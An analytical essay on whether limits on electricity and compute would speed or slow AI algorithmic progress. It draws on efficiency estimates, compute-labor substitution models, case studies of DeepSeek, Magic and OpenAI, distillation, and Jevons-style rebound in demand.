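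Recent reviews have not narrowed the range of estimates much. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives 3 to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2 to 6, but relies on a single 2024 study. In October, Tadepalli found that estimates still differed by an order of magnitude. In Tadepalli's model of whether AI research could keep accelerating without more compute, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

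An efficiency gain of 2 to 6 times a year seems a reasonable estimate for pre-training while compute is growing. The figure of 10 times a year for all training is a guess, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and it is based on measurements that end in 2025.

For a power ceiling, the rate of efficiency gains at constant compute matters more, and the evidence suggests this rate is lower. Patel and Han's estimate is 1.9 times a year. Byrnes's nanochat numbers, leaving out cheaper hardware, show a gain of 100 times in seven years, which is also 1.9 times a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), using an earlier version of Gundlach's results, finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did, but about every 13 months, or 1.9 times a year, with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

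The close agreement is partly coincidence. Forethought's figure comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, which happened before Patel and Han's period begins. It includes little of the gain from better data, which accounts for most of their result. All three estimates are for models far smaller than today's. Still, none of them supports a rate of 3 or more without growth in compute.

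### How a limit on compute also limits algorithms

If large efficiency gains appear only at large scale, a power ceiling leaves a developer with less compute and also makes its best methods less efficient than they would have been at the scale it had planned. Gundlach and colleagues name energy constraints among the limits that could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

For example, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew by about 63% a year while compute grew 4.1-fold a year. If a limit on power had held compute growth to the 40% a year that comes from more efficient chips, the same relationship implies that the lead would have grown by only about 12% a year. Measured algorithmic progress would have slowed even if researchers had worked exactly as before.

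Only part of that slowdown would be a new loss. A developer that already uses Transformers counts their growing advantage over LSTMs among the gains it expects from more compute. The additional loss would come from new scale-dependent methods, which would deliver little of their benefit until compute grew. Researchers could also miss such a method, since Gundlach and colleagues point out that it may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in small experiments.

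Efficiency gains may depend on scale more than their reconstruction suggests. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows with compute instead of staying at 2 times, reaching 7 times at 10²² FLOP in one and 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Reinforcement learning, which here means training on problems that software can check, probably also works better on larger models, because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to reinforce. Forethought finds no conclusive evidence of how strong that effect is.

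Some gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought also cites research which found that data filtering, the removal of low-quality text, helps when compute is scarce and does harm when it is plentiful. Developers under a power limit would have good reason to work on filtering, but they would lose much of the benefit once the limit was lifted. Other improvements to data may remain more useful as compute grows. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considered better data the more likely explanation. A power limit would slow this kind of progress less, although producing synthetic data also takes compute.

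These differences change how much algorithmic progress would have to speed up to make up for missing power. The earlier estimate, that progress would have to become about 2.3 times as fast to deliver a twelvefold gain in a year, assumed that the threefold rate would hold at constant compute. If a developer's algorithms improve only 1.9-fold a year once compute stops growing, progress would have to become nearly four times as fast. If Epoch AI's guess of tenfold progress is right and that rate would hold at constant compute, progress would have to become only 1.6 times as fast, but the scale-dependence results make it doubtful that the rate would hold.

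### A trend is not a response to scarcity

None of these studies shows what developers do when compute runs short, because they cover years in which the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold annually, and they have no comparison group whose compute stopped growing. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed during the period they studied. They found only one pronounced break, at the start of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and no shortage of compute explains it.

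Epoch AI lists the effect of a compute shortage on software progress as a question that still needs study. Until it is studied, rapid software progress is weak evidence that a shortage would speed it up.

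## How a shortage of computing slows research itself

Scarce compute makes better algorithms more valuable but also harder to find. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a language model will help, so they train one small model with the change and one without it, compare the results, and repeat the test at larger sizes to see whether the advantage holds. A developer will risk the change in a major training run only after these tests.

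Most research ideas fail, and every failed idea uses some compute. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and that most of the time went into ideas that didn't work. The estimate is very uncertain.

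### What small experiments miss

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separated improvements that depend on scale from those that help at every scale. Using published results, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts designs, and classed both as dependent on compute. They estimated gains of only about 1.7 each for two methods they classed as independent of compute: rotary embeddings, which encode word order, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a steady range.

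They then tested several methods on two sizes of model:

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Both, plus faster attention software | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier tokens. Multi-query attention reduces the data that a model stores about earlier text. A researcher who had only enough computing to train the smaller model would have rejected both, because both made training less efficient. Yet multi-query attention makes large models much faster to run, and developers have used it in several, including Google's PaLM.

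Sanderson and colleagues conclude that language models would keep improving even if compute stopped growing. That seems right, but the improvements might be small. The combined gain from the methods that supposedly don't depend on scale fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they may depend on scale too, with gains that shrink rather than grow as models get larger. The evidence is limited because the two sizes are close together and the training runs stopped at 50,000 steps, when a full run takes about 600,000. Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. At the larger size, sparse attention ended with a lower error than the standard model but has a gain below 1.

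Growth in hardware may itself have given researchers easy discoveries to make. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out that each new scale let people invent algorithms that nobody could have tried before. OpenAI found that efficiency in image classification doubled every 16 months, but it measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance, which leaves out most such discoveries. Epoch AI included them and estimated a doubling time of 9 months. Under a limit on power, researchers would lose this source of new ideas.

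### How much compute goes to experiments

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is uncertain because it depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02.

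These are shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations, because chips sit idle more often during research, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run. Still, the pattern holds for companies of very different sizes. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can copy some of what their rivals discover.

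A developer can keep enlarging its final training runs by cutting experiments, but not for long. Suppose its research and development compute stays flat and final runs use 10% of it this year. If next year's final runs use four times as much, they will take 40%, and experiments will fall by a third, from 90% to 60%. Another fourfold increase the year after would need 160% of the available compute. Giving up final runs altogether this year would free only enough compute for 11% more experiments.

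### Labor and compute in research

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula for how much output comes from given amounts of each input. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, uses this one:

speed of progress = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is the labor of researchers, human or artificial. Both start at 1, so the speed does too. The weight α sets how much compute matters at that point. At α = 0.5, 1% more compute helps as much as 1% more labor. The last constant, ρ, determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements if ρ is negative and substitutes if it is positive.

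Suppose the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2. If labor grows without limit while compute stays at 1, the labor term shrinks toward zero and the speed of progress approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(−5), or 32 times its original value. If compute halves and labor stays the same, the speed is [0.5 × 0.5^(−0.2) + 0.5]^(−5), or about 70% of what it was.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed with unlimited labor | Speed with half the compute | Speed with a quarter of the compute | Labor needed to make up for having a quarter |
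|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2× | 67% | 40% | no amount is enough |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6× | 69% | 45% | 29× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32× | 70% | 48% | 7× |
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 71% | 50% | 4× |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | no limit | 73% | 58% | 2× |

The value of ρ greatly affects what unlimited labor could achieve, but has very little effect on the immediate loss from halving compute. It also affects how many researchers a developer would have to hire to make up for lost compute. A developer left with a quarter of its planned compute would need anywhere from twice as many researchers to more than it could ever hire, depending on ρ.

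The immediate loss depends more on the weights, and equal weights may understate the importance of compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending at leading labs. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending equals its weight. With a weight of two thirds and ρ at 0, halving compute would cut research to 63% of its original speed, and a developer with a quarter of the compute would need 16 times the labor to maintain that speed.

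### Can researchers replace compute?

The two elasticities that Whitfill and Wu estimated, 2.58 and −0.10, differ so much because the first counts raw compute, while the second counts near-frontier experiments, which are close in size to the largest training runs.

As compute became cheaper, labs bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their research spending. Companies do this when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage. If the price of compute is measured by the cost of such an experiment, labs were spending a growing share on an input that was becoming more expensive, so compute must have been hard to replace with researchers.

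There are reasons to doubt both estimates. Allowing for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute, the measure used in one estimate, were the right one. The other estimate relies on Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a fixed ratio between research and training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show what labs do when that number changes.

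Whitfill and Wu also tried other samples and methods. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.77 for raw compute and from −0.77 to 0.13 for near-frontier experiments. They call these results qualitatively similar, but changing only how they calculated the price of compute produced the 0.89 estimate, which implies that compute and labor are complements.

The estimate based on the near-frontier measure makes compute look hardest to replace, but it also implies the least harm to research from a power ceiling that freezes compute. The measure depends only on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which stays the same if both are frozen. A developer that stopped enlarging its training runs could do as many near-frontier experiments as before, so its research would not slow down, though it would miss the methods that need a larger scale.

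Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Estimates from the rest of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, but Forethought's article gives several reasons to expect compute to be less of a bottleneck:

- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper. When efficiency doubles, a lab can do twice as many experiments at the same level of capability, so its supply of experiments grows even if its compute doesn't.
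- Labs may not need near-frontier experiments. The number that the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, and algorithmic progress did not slow.
- The estimates from other industries are about having more workers, not better ones. Eight AI researchers answered a survey about a lab where everyone was as good as its top employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast.
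- Labs can reorganize. They can design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or work on improvements that need little compute.

The argument about near-frontier experiments is the most convincing because it is based on past events, although those experiments were also growing in size. Some of the other arguments apply mainly to a future with millions of AI researchers. A developer with a human staff and a substation due in two years has less room to reorganize.

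Ho and Whitfill think the debate needs experiments more than further models. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the algorithms. They also suggest testing how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones. However, few organizations have the budget to run such tests at frontier scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), first published by METR in July, suggests two cheaper versions. Labs could use AI agents in place of the human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

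### Forecasts for slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

In this model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, regardless of labor. Growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

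They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 rather than 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than on the existing trend. The delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

In OpenAI's data, compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If a power ceiling limited a developer's compute growth to the 40% a year that comes from better chips, the model implies that the time horizon would double about every two years instead of every seven months.

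Leaving labor out of the model changes the result only slightly. When labor is included, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues seem to have given labor the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill estimated for compute, and correcting this would bring the result closer to 50%.

They also found that the time horizon rose steadily with compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, though it leveled off somewhat among the largest models. If the leveling off is real, the delays would be longer.

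More recent data fit the forecast less well. METR figures that Tadepalli cites show the time horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023, while the world's AI computing capacity doubled about every seven months. Something other than growth in compute seems to have sped up progress, so the strict proportionality is doubtful. A slowdown in compute would probably still slow progress, but perhaps by less than the model predicts.

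### Researchers that run on electricity

Human researchers need hardly any electricity, while AI researchers run on the same limited power as the experiments. With a human staff, halving compute leaves research at about 70% of its earlier speed when ρ is −0.2. If AI did all the work, halving compute would halve the number of both researchers and experiments, so research would fall to 50% of its earlier speed whatever the value of ρ.

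Labs are already giving AI systems more of their research compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share it used to run AI on its own coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, but OpenAI's figure does not show how large the share now is.

AI researchers could also make up for some of the missing power, because each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of them. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating without more compute. They multiply three quantities:

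1. how much algorithmic efficiency increases with research effort, which they put at about 1
2. how much research effort increases with each point on Epoch AI's index of model capability
3. how much the index rises with algorithmic efficiency, which they put at about 6.5

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each point on the index would have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

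Anthropic staff said in a survey that its Claude model had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over a 16-point rise in the index, which gives about 9% a point. That is below the threshold, and the survey answer is probably too high. But the 9% is an average over a period that began in early 2025, and they expect the true figure to be rising.

Their calculation also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. In an appendix, they consider an extreme case in which capability depends on training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once algorithm quality exceeds training compute, better algorithms don't help until compute grows. In that case, even brilliant AI researchers working under a power ceiling would be developing methods that couldn't improve capability until more compute was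 available.

Tadepalli's model, which also holds compute fixed, gives a more optimistic result. Acceleration continues only if efficiency doubles at least once for each doubling of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of staff, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. A similar ratio for the growing share of research tasks that AI can do is 3.45. Acceleration continued in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of simulations.

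This is probably too optimistic for a developer under a power ceiling. The model includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training runs cannot slow them down. The efficiency estimate also comes from years when compute was growing. If efficiency improved only 1.9-fold a year, the rate that small-scale studies suggest for constant compute, the ratio would be about 0.75 and the acceleration would fade.

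AI systems that do research are likely to be most useful where checking a result takes little compute. OpenAI says that, in what it calls a "compute-constrained world", GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several improvements to the software that serves the company's models. A lab can test such software without training a new model.

Improvements of this kind eventually run out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up a heavily optimized entry in the training contest. According to The Decoder, the models' estimated expenditure horizons, the spending at which AI stops being cheaper than people, ranged from zero to $3,300. Under a power limit, AI systems that do research might therefore bring a burst of progress, followed by a slowdown when the remaining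 improvements need large experiments.

### When the incentive outweighs the lost experiments

The estimate from energy patents was that a power limit would increase research on algorithms by about 7% to 12%. Suppose a developer assigns 10% more labor to algorithms, and its compute is still short by a factor of 1.8 after it gets around part of the limit. With equal weights and ρ at −0.2, the shortage alone would cut the speed of research to 74% of what it would have been. The additional labor would raise that to only 77%. To make up for the whole loss, the developer would need almost twice as many researchers.

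The developer could instead move compute to research from other uses. If research normally took 40% of its compute, the developer would have to raise that share to 72% to make up for the same shortage. Customers, whose payments fund the research, would be left with less than half of their usual share.

If compute has a weight of two thirds and ρ is 0, 10% more labor makes up for only about a 5% shortage of compute. A developer that had planned to quadruple its compute in a year would fall that far short of its plan within a few weeks.

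The incentive to find better algorithms outweighs the loss of compute where research needs few experiments. With 10% more labor and compute short by a factor of 1.8, research speeds up if compute's weight is below about 14%. With a quarter of the planned compute, the weight has to be below about 6%. Work on faster software for running models might meet that condition, but work on a new architecture that has to be tested at several sizes almost certainly would not. If AI systems supply the additional labor, even less research qualifies, because they use some of the same power.

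## What developers short of computing have done

Companies that have long had less computing power than their rivals offer some evidence of whether scarcity speeds or slows the search for better algorithms. Chinese developers are the clearest case. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

American export controls are part of the reason. They bar sales to China of NVIDIA's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations. But the shortage has been only partial. China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) explains that the rules restricted where a chip went rather than who used it, so a customer in Shenzhen could legally use chips remotely in a Malaysian data center. Smugglers also supplied chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that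 over 1.5 GW of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China. In November 2026 the US government began to require licenses for data centers in five countries that host advanced chips for Chinese users, too late to affect Chinese models already released.

### How DeepSeek saves compute and memory

DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known for efficiency. According to Epoch AI, its V3 model, released in December 2024, performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the training compute. Many of DeepSeek's methods concern attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. The model keeps data about every earlier token in a cache, so a longer text takes more memory and more arithmetic per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the company's V4 models, which can take in a million tokens. At that length, attention uses more computing resources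 than any other step.

| Method | How it works | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention (V3) | Stores a compressed version of the data about each earlier token | Memory |
| Shared experts (V3) | Sends every token through some common parts of the model, so the specialized parts need not all learn the same basics | Compute |
| Load balancing without a penalty (V3) | Keeps the specialized parts equally busy by adjusting which tokens they get, with little interference in what they learn | Compute |
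| Compressed sparse attention (V4) | Merges the data for several tokens into one entry, then reads only the most relevant entries | Compute and memory |
| Heavily compressed attention (V4) | Merges many more tokens into each entry, then reads all the entries | Compute and memory |
| Muon (V4) | Adjusts the parameters by a different procedure, so the model learns faster | Training compute |
| 4-bit numbers (V4) | Stores most of the parameters at low precision | Memory |

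With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much cache as the earlier V3.2. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much arithmetic and 7% as much cache. The savings are much smaller on short texts, where V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2 because it uses 49 billion parameters for each token instead of 37 billion.

DeepSeek has continued in the same direction. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but uses only about 8 billion of them to read a token and 16 billion to write one. Its cache takes about 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens fit in less than a gigabyte. An update in October cut the cost of a typical agent task from 3.3 to 1.3 yuan but did not clearly improve general reasoning.

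Most of these large gains reduce the computing needed to run models rather than to train them. DeepSeek has not used its efficiency to shrink its training runs. Training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 2.4 times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3.

### Where Chinese developers stood in 2026

DeepSeek placed V4-Pro three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested it in April and put the gap at about eight months. V4-Pro did worse on the non-public tests that CAISI included. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

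V4-Pro was cheap for its ability, but OpenAI, with far more computing, had also built a cheap and efficient model. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar capability. V4-Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it.

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. The gap was much wider on hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed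 an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 is weak evidence that scarcity leads to efficiency, because Moonshot does not seem to have been very short of chips when it trained the model. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a report from the technology news site The Information that chips in data centers outside China were vital to the training.

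### What a chip shortage can show about power

Export controls limit how many good chips a developer can get, while a power ceiling limits how much electricity its chips can use. Both reduce the FLOP available, so both make methods like DeepSeek's more valuable. But a developer short of power can switch to more efficient chips, whereas one short of good chips can use worse ones and draw more electricity for the same amount of computing.

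Even DeepSeek, the developer most famous for better algorithms, has put much of its effort into getting more hardware. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek plans to begin training a frontier model on Huawei chips at the end of 2026, and that the full results may not be clear until 2028.

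The larger difference is that Chinese developers have had rivals with plentiful computing to learn from. Parekh writes that DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, then three to six months, could grow to nine months if Chinese developers could no longer train on the output of American models. If a power limit applied to every leading developer, none would have such rivals to learn from.

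### Magic's tenfold claim

The American startup Magic, which builds coding models, more closely fits the idea that scarcity leads to algorithmic breakthroughs. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), Magic explains that it lacks the 100,000 chips of a big lab and so has "only one way: algorithmic efficiency". It reports that its pre-training is over ten times as efficient as that of the leading open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). It also reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, the pre-trained-only version of V4-Pro, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, at a cost of around $500,000.

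Magic measured how well each model predicts text that Magic's own models had not trained on. It trained models at several sizes, fitted a curve through their results, and read off how much compute its method needs to match each open model. Dividing the open model's training compute by that number gives these gains:

| Text to predict | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Moonshot's Kimi K2 | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
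|---|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 48× | 31× | 47× |
| Recent research papers | 45× | 41× | 35× |
| Worked solutions to math problems | 127× | 58× | 15× |
| Math papers | 21× | 16× | 22× |

Outsiders can check only the open models' results in this comparison. These models' parameters are public, and Fireworks, a company that hosts AI models, confirmed how well the models predict the text. Magic has not released its model, its private test material or its recipe. The post gives total training compute for Magic's runs, but not the parameter and token counts needed to recalculate it.

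Models that predict text equally well can also differ in usefulness. After a short round of reinforcement learning, the Magic model that had matched V4 Pro Base solved 31% of a private set of competition math problems. The finished V4-Pro solved 65%, though it had probably received far more reinforcement learning. A Magic model with ten times the pre-training compute solved 72%. Magic also gives low priority to subjects such as local news and sports, so some of its advantage may come from training on a narrower range of material.

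If the gain is as large as Magic reports, it is the best evidence that a developer can make up for a large shortage of compute. Magic attributes the gain to tens of changes to the model, the training procedure and the data. To judge each change, it trains three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change if the trend suggests that it will help at large scale. Looking for improvements that depend on scale in this way takes little compute. Magic found that many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for big ones.

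It is harder to attribute Magic's efficiency gains to its shortage of chips. By the company's own measure, its efficiency improved only 1.9-fold between late 2024 and early 2026, then another 11-fold by July and another 24-fold by September, or about 500-fold in all. Magic had fewer chips than the big labs throughout, so something else must explain why progress was slow and then fast. Magic says its early training runs kept failing and it first had to build a stable foundation.

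Magic's figures also make it doubtful that scarcity usually leads to efficiency. NVIDIA makes the chips that other developers are short of, yet its Nemotron was over four times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro by Magic's overall measure. Most of that lead comes from math, and the two models are about equal on code.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI has far more compute than Magic or DeepSeek, but it too released a better model, GPT-5, that took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to the methods behind reasoning models, which developers apply after pre-training, in post-training, and which raise efficiency roughly tenfold. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, and the new methods could match the result with $20 million of pre-training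 and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could manage under competitive pressure to release something soon. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw that as "a big disaster".

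OpenAI was therefore short of compute for experiments only in the sense that every developer would like more. Its spending on research and development compute nearly doubled, to a projected $9 billion in 2025. It found a much more efficient method while its total compute was growing, and competition explains the smaller training run better than scarcity does.

Epoch AI expected training runs to grow again. Post-training had been growing so fast that within about a year it would make up a large part of total training compute, and further growth would then require bigger runs. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept adding chips. A sudden jump requires both a method that has not yet been used at full scale and the hardware to use it at that scale, and OpenAI came to have both without any limit on power.

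### Are compute-poor developers really faster?

Epoch AI concludes that developers with little compute probably innovate more slowly than those with a lot. A developer with abundant compute can run more experiments, gains more from methods that improve with scale, and can pay for better staff. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which both have abundant compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. A shortage of compute could plausibly have the opposite effect because, as Epoch AI notes, it gives a developer more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a developer with enormous training runs loses more if a new method fails.

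Some of their apparent efficiency comes from copying. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Imitators avoid many of the failed experiments that went into the discovery. However, frontier labs can also copy developers with less compute, for example by reading DeepSeek's papers.

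Distillation is harder for the frontier labs to benefit from. Epoch AI roughly estimates that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from conversations with Anthropic's Claude, far more than the 4 billion or so that were enough to transfer much of R1's ability to smaller models. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 94% on a math benchmark, compared with R1's 97%, and 62% on a science benchmark, compared with R1's 72%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

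A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, at four months, and CAISI puts V4-Pro's at eight. If effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, a lag of four to eight months corresponds to 2.3 to 5.2 times less effective compute. A developer that far behind with a tenth of the compute gets about two to four times as much out of each FLOP as frontier developers do. Distillation alone could account for this, in which case faster invention contributed little.

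The best-known efficient developers are also an unusual sample, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models and describe their methods, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of theirs secret. Magic could not include the American frontier models in its comparison because their base versions are not available. A frontier lab might have made the same improvements years ago without anyone outside knowing.

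Survivorship adds to the bias, because a company that ran short of compute and found no better algorithms would probably have stopped training large models, and few people would study it. Parekh reports that after the new rule on rented chips, a researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether.

One comparison partly avoids these problems. Magic cites evidence that Kimi K3's pre-training was 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, and that the pre-training of Muse Spark, from compute-rich Meta, was 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. Two models prove little, but they give no sign that the company with less compute was improving faster.

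The shift in Chinese research topics after the 2022 export controls is evidence that scarcity changes what researchers work on. DeepSeek's focus on long texts and small caches fits that pattern. It is much more doubtful that scarcity also makes algorithms improve faster overall.

### Rebound

DeepSeek, Magic and OpenAI all became more efficient and kept looking for more compute. When DeepSeek's R1 became famous in early 2025, many people expected better algorithms to reduce demand for chips. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can lower costs so much that people use more of it in total.

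Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If efficiency doubles and developers pass on the whole saving, the price halves. With an elasticity of ε, use rises by a factor of 2^ε. Each use takes half the compute, so total compute changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1):

| Elasticity of demand | AI use after efficiency doubles | Total compute |
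|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | unchanged |
| 1.1 | +114% | +7% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

A power ceiling keeps total compute from rising, so the same elasticity determines the value of another gigawatt. If the elasticity is above 1, each efficiency gain makes extra power more valuable, because customers would buy the additional output after only a small price cut. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling efficiency would halve the value of extra power, and enough progress would make the ceiling irrelevant.

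Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to increase spending on compute, because cheaper AI can replace more human work and better algorithms make large training runs more valuable. The second effect depends on the type of improvement. DeepSeek's V3 methods should help at the largest scales, so they give frontier labs a reason to train bigger models. Distillation mainly lets more companies match existing models.

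Spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold while the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year. Greater efficiency therefore does not always reduce spending. This does not show that efficiency caused the growth, since investors might have spent as much without the efficiency gains.

Direct measurements of demand suggest a weaker rebound. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 for businesses buying access to language models, which they think leaves limited scope for a Jevons effect. *State of AI* (2026), based on 100 trillion tokens of use, finds that demand is inelastic overall, although people have used some very cheap models for so many more tasks that total use increased.

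Demand may respond more to price in the long run, as businesses find new uses. Coding agents used 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 and 118,000 in October, while quality-adjusted prices fell, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). But people also give harder tasks to more capable models, which may explain some of the increase. The paper's attempts to isolate the effect of price give estimates ranging from slightly more tokens at lower prices to slightly fewer.

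The rebound fails once customers have most of what they want. As computers became vastly cheaper, American spending on them rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. That share then fell, even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI expects AI to avoid this decline because it could eventually do most human work, and wages are about 60% of US GDP, compared with about 0.6% for computing hardware. By the same argument, better algorithms would reduce the demand for compute if AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot.

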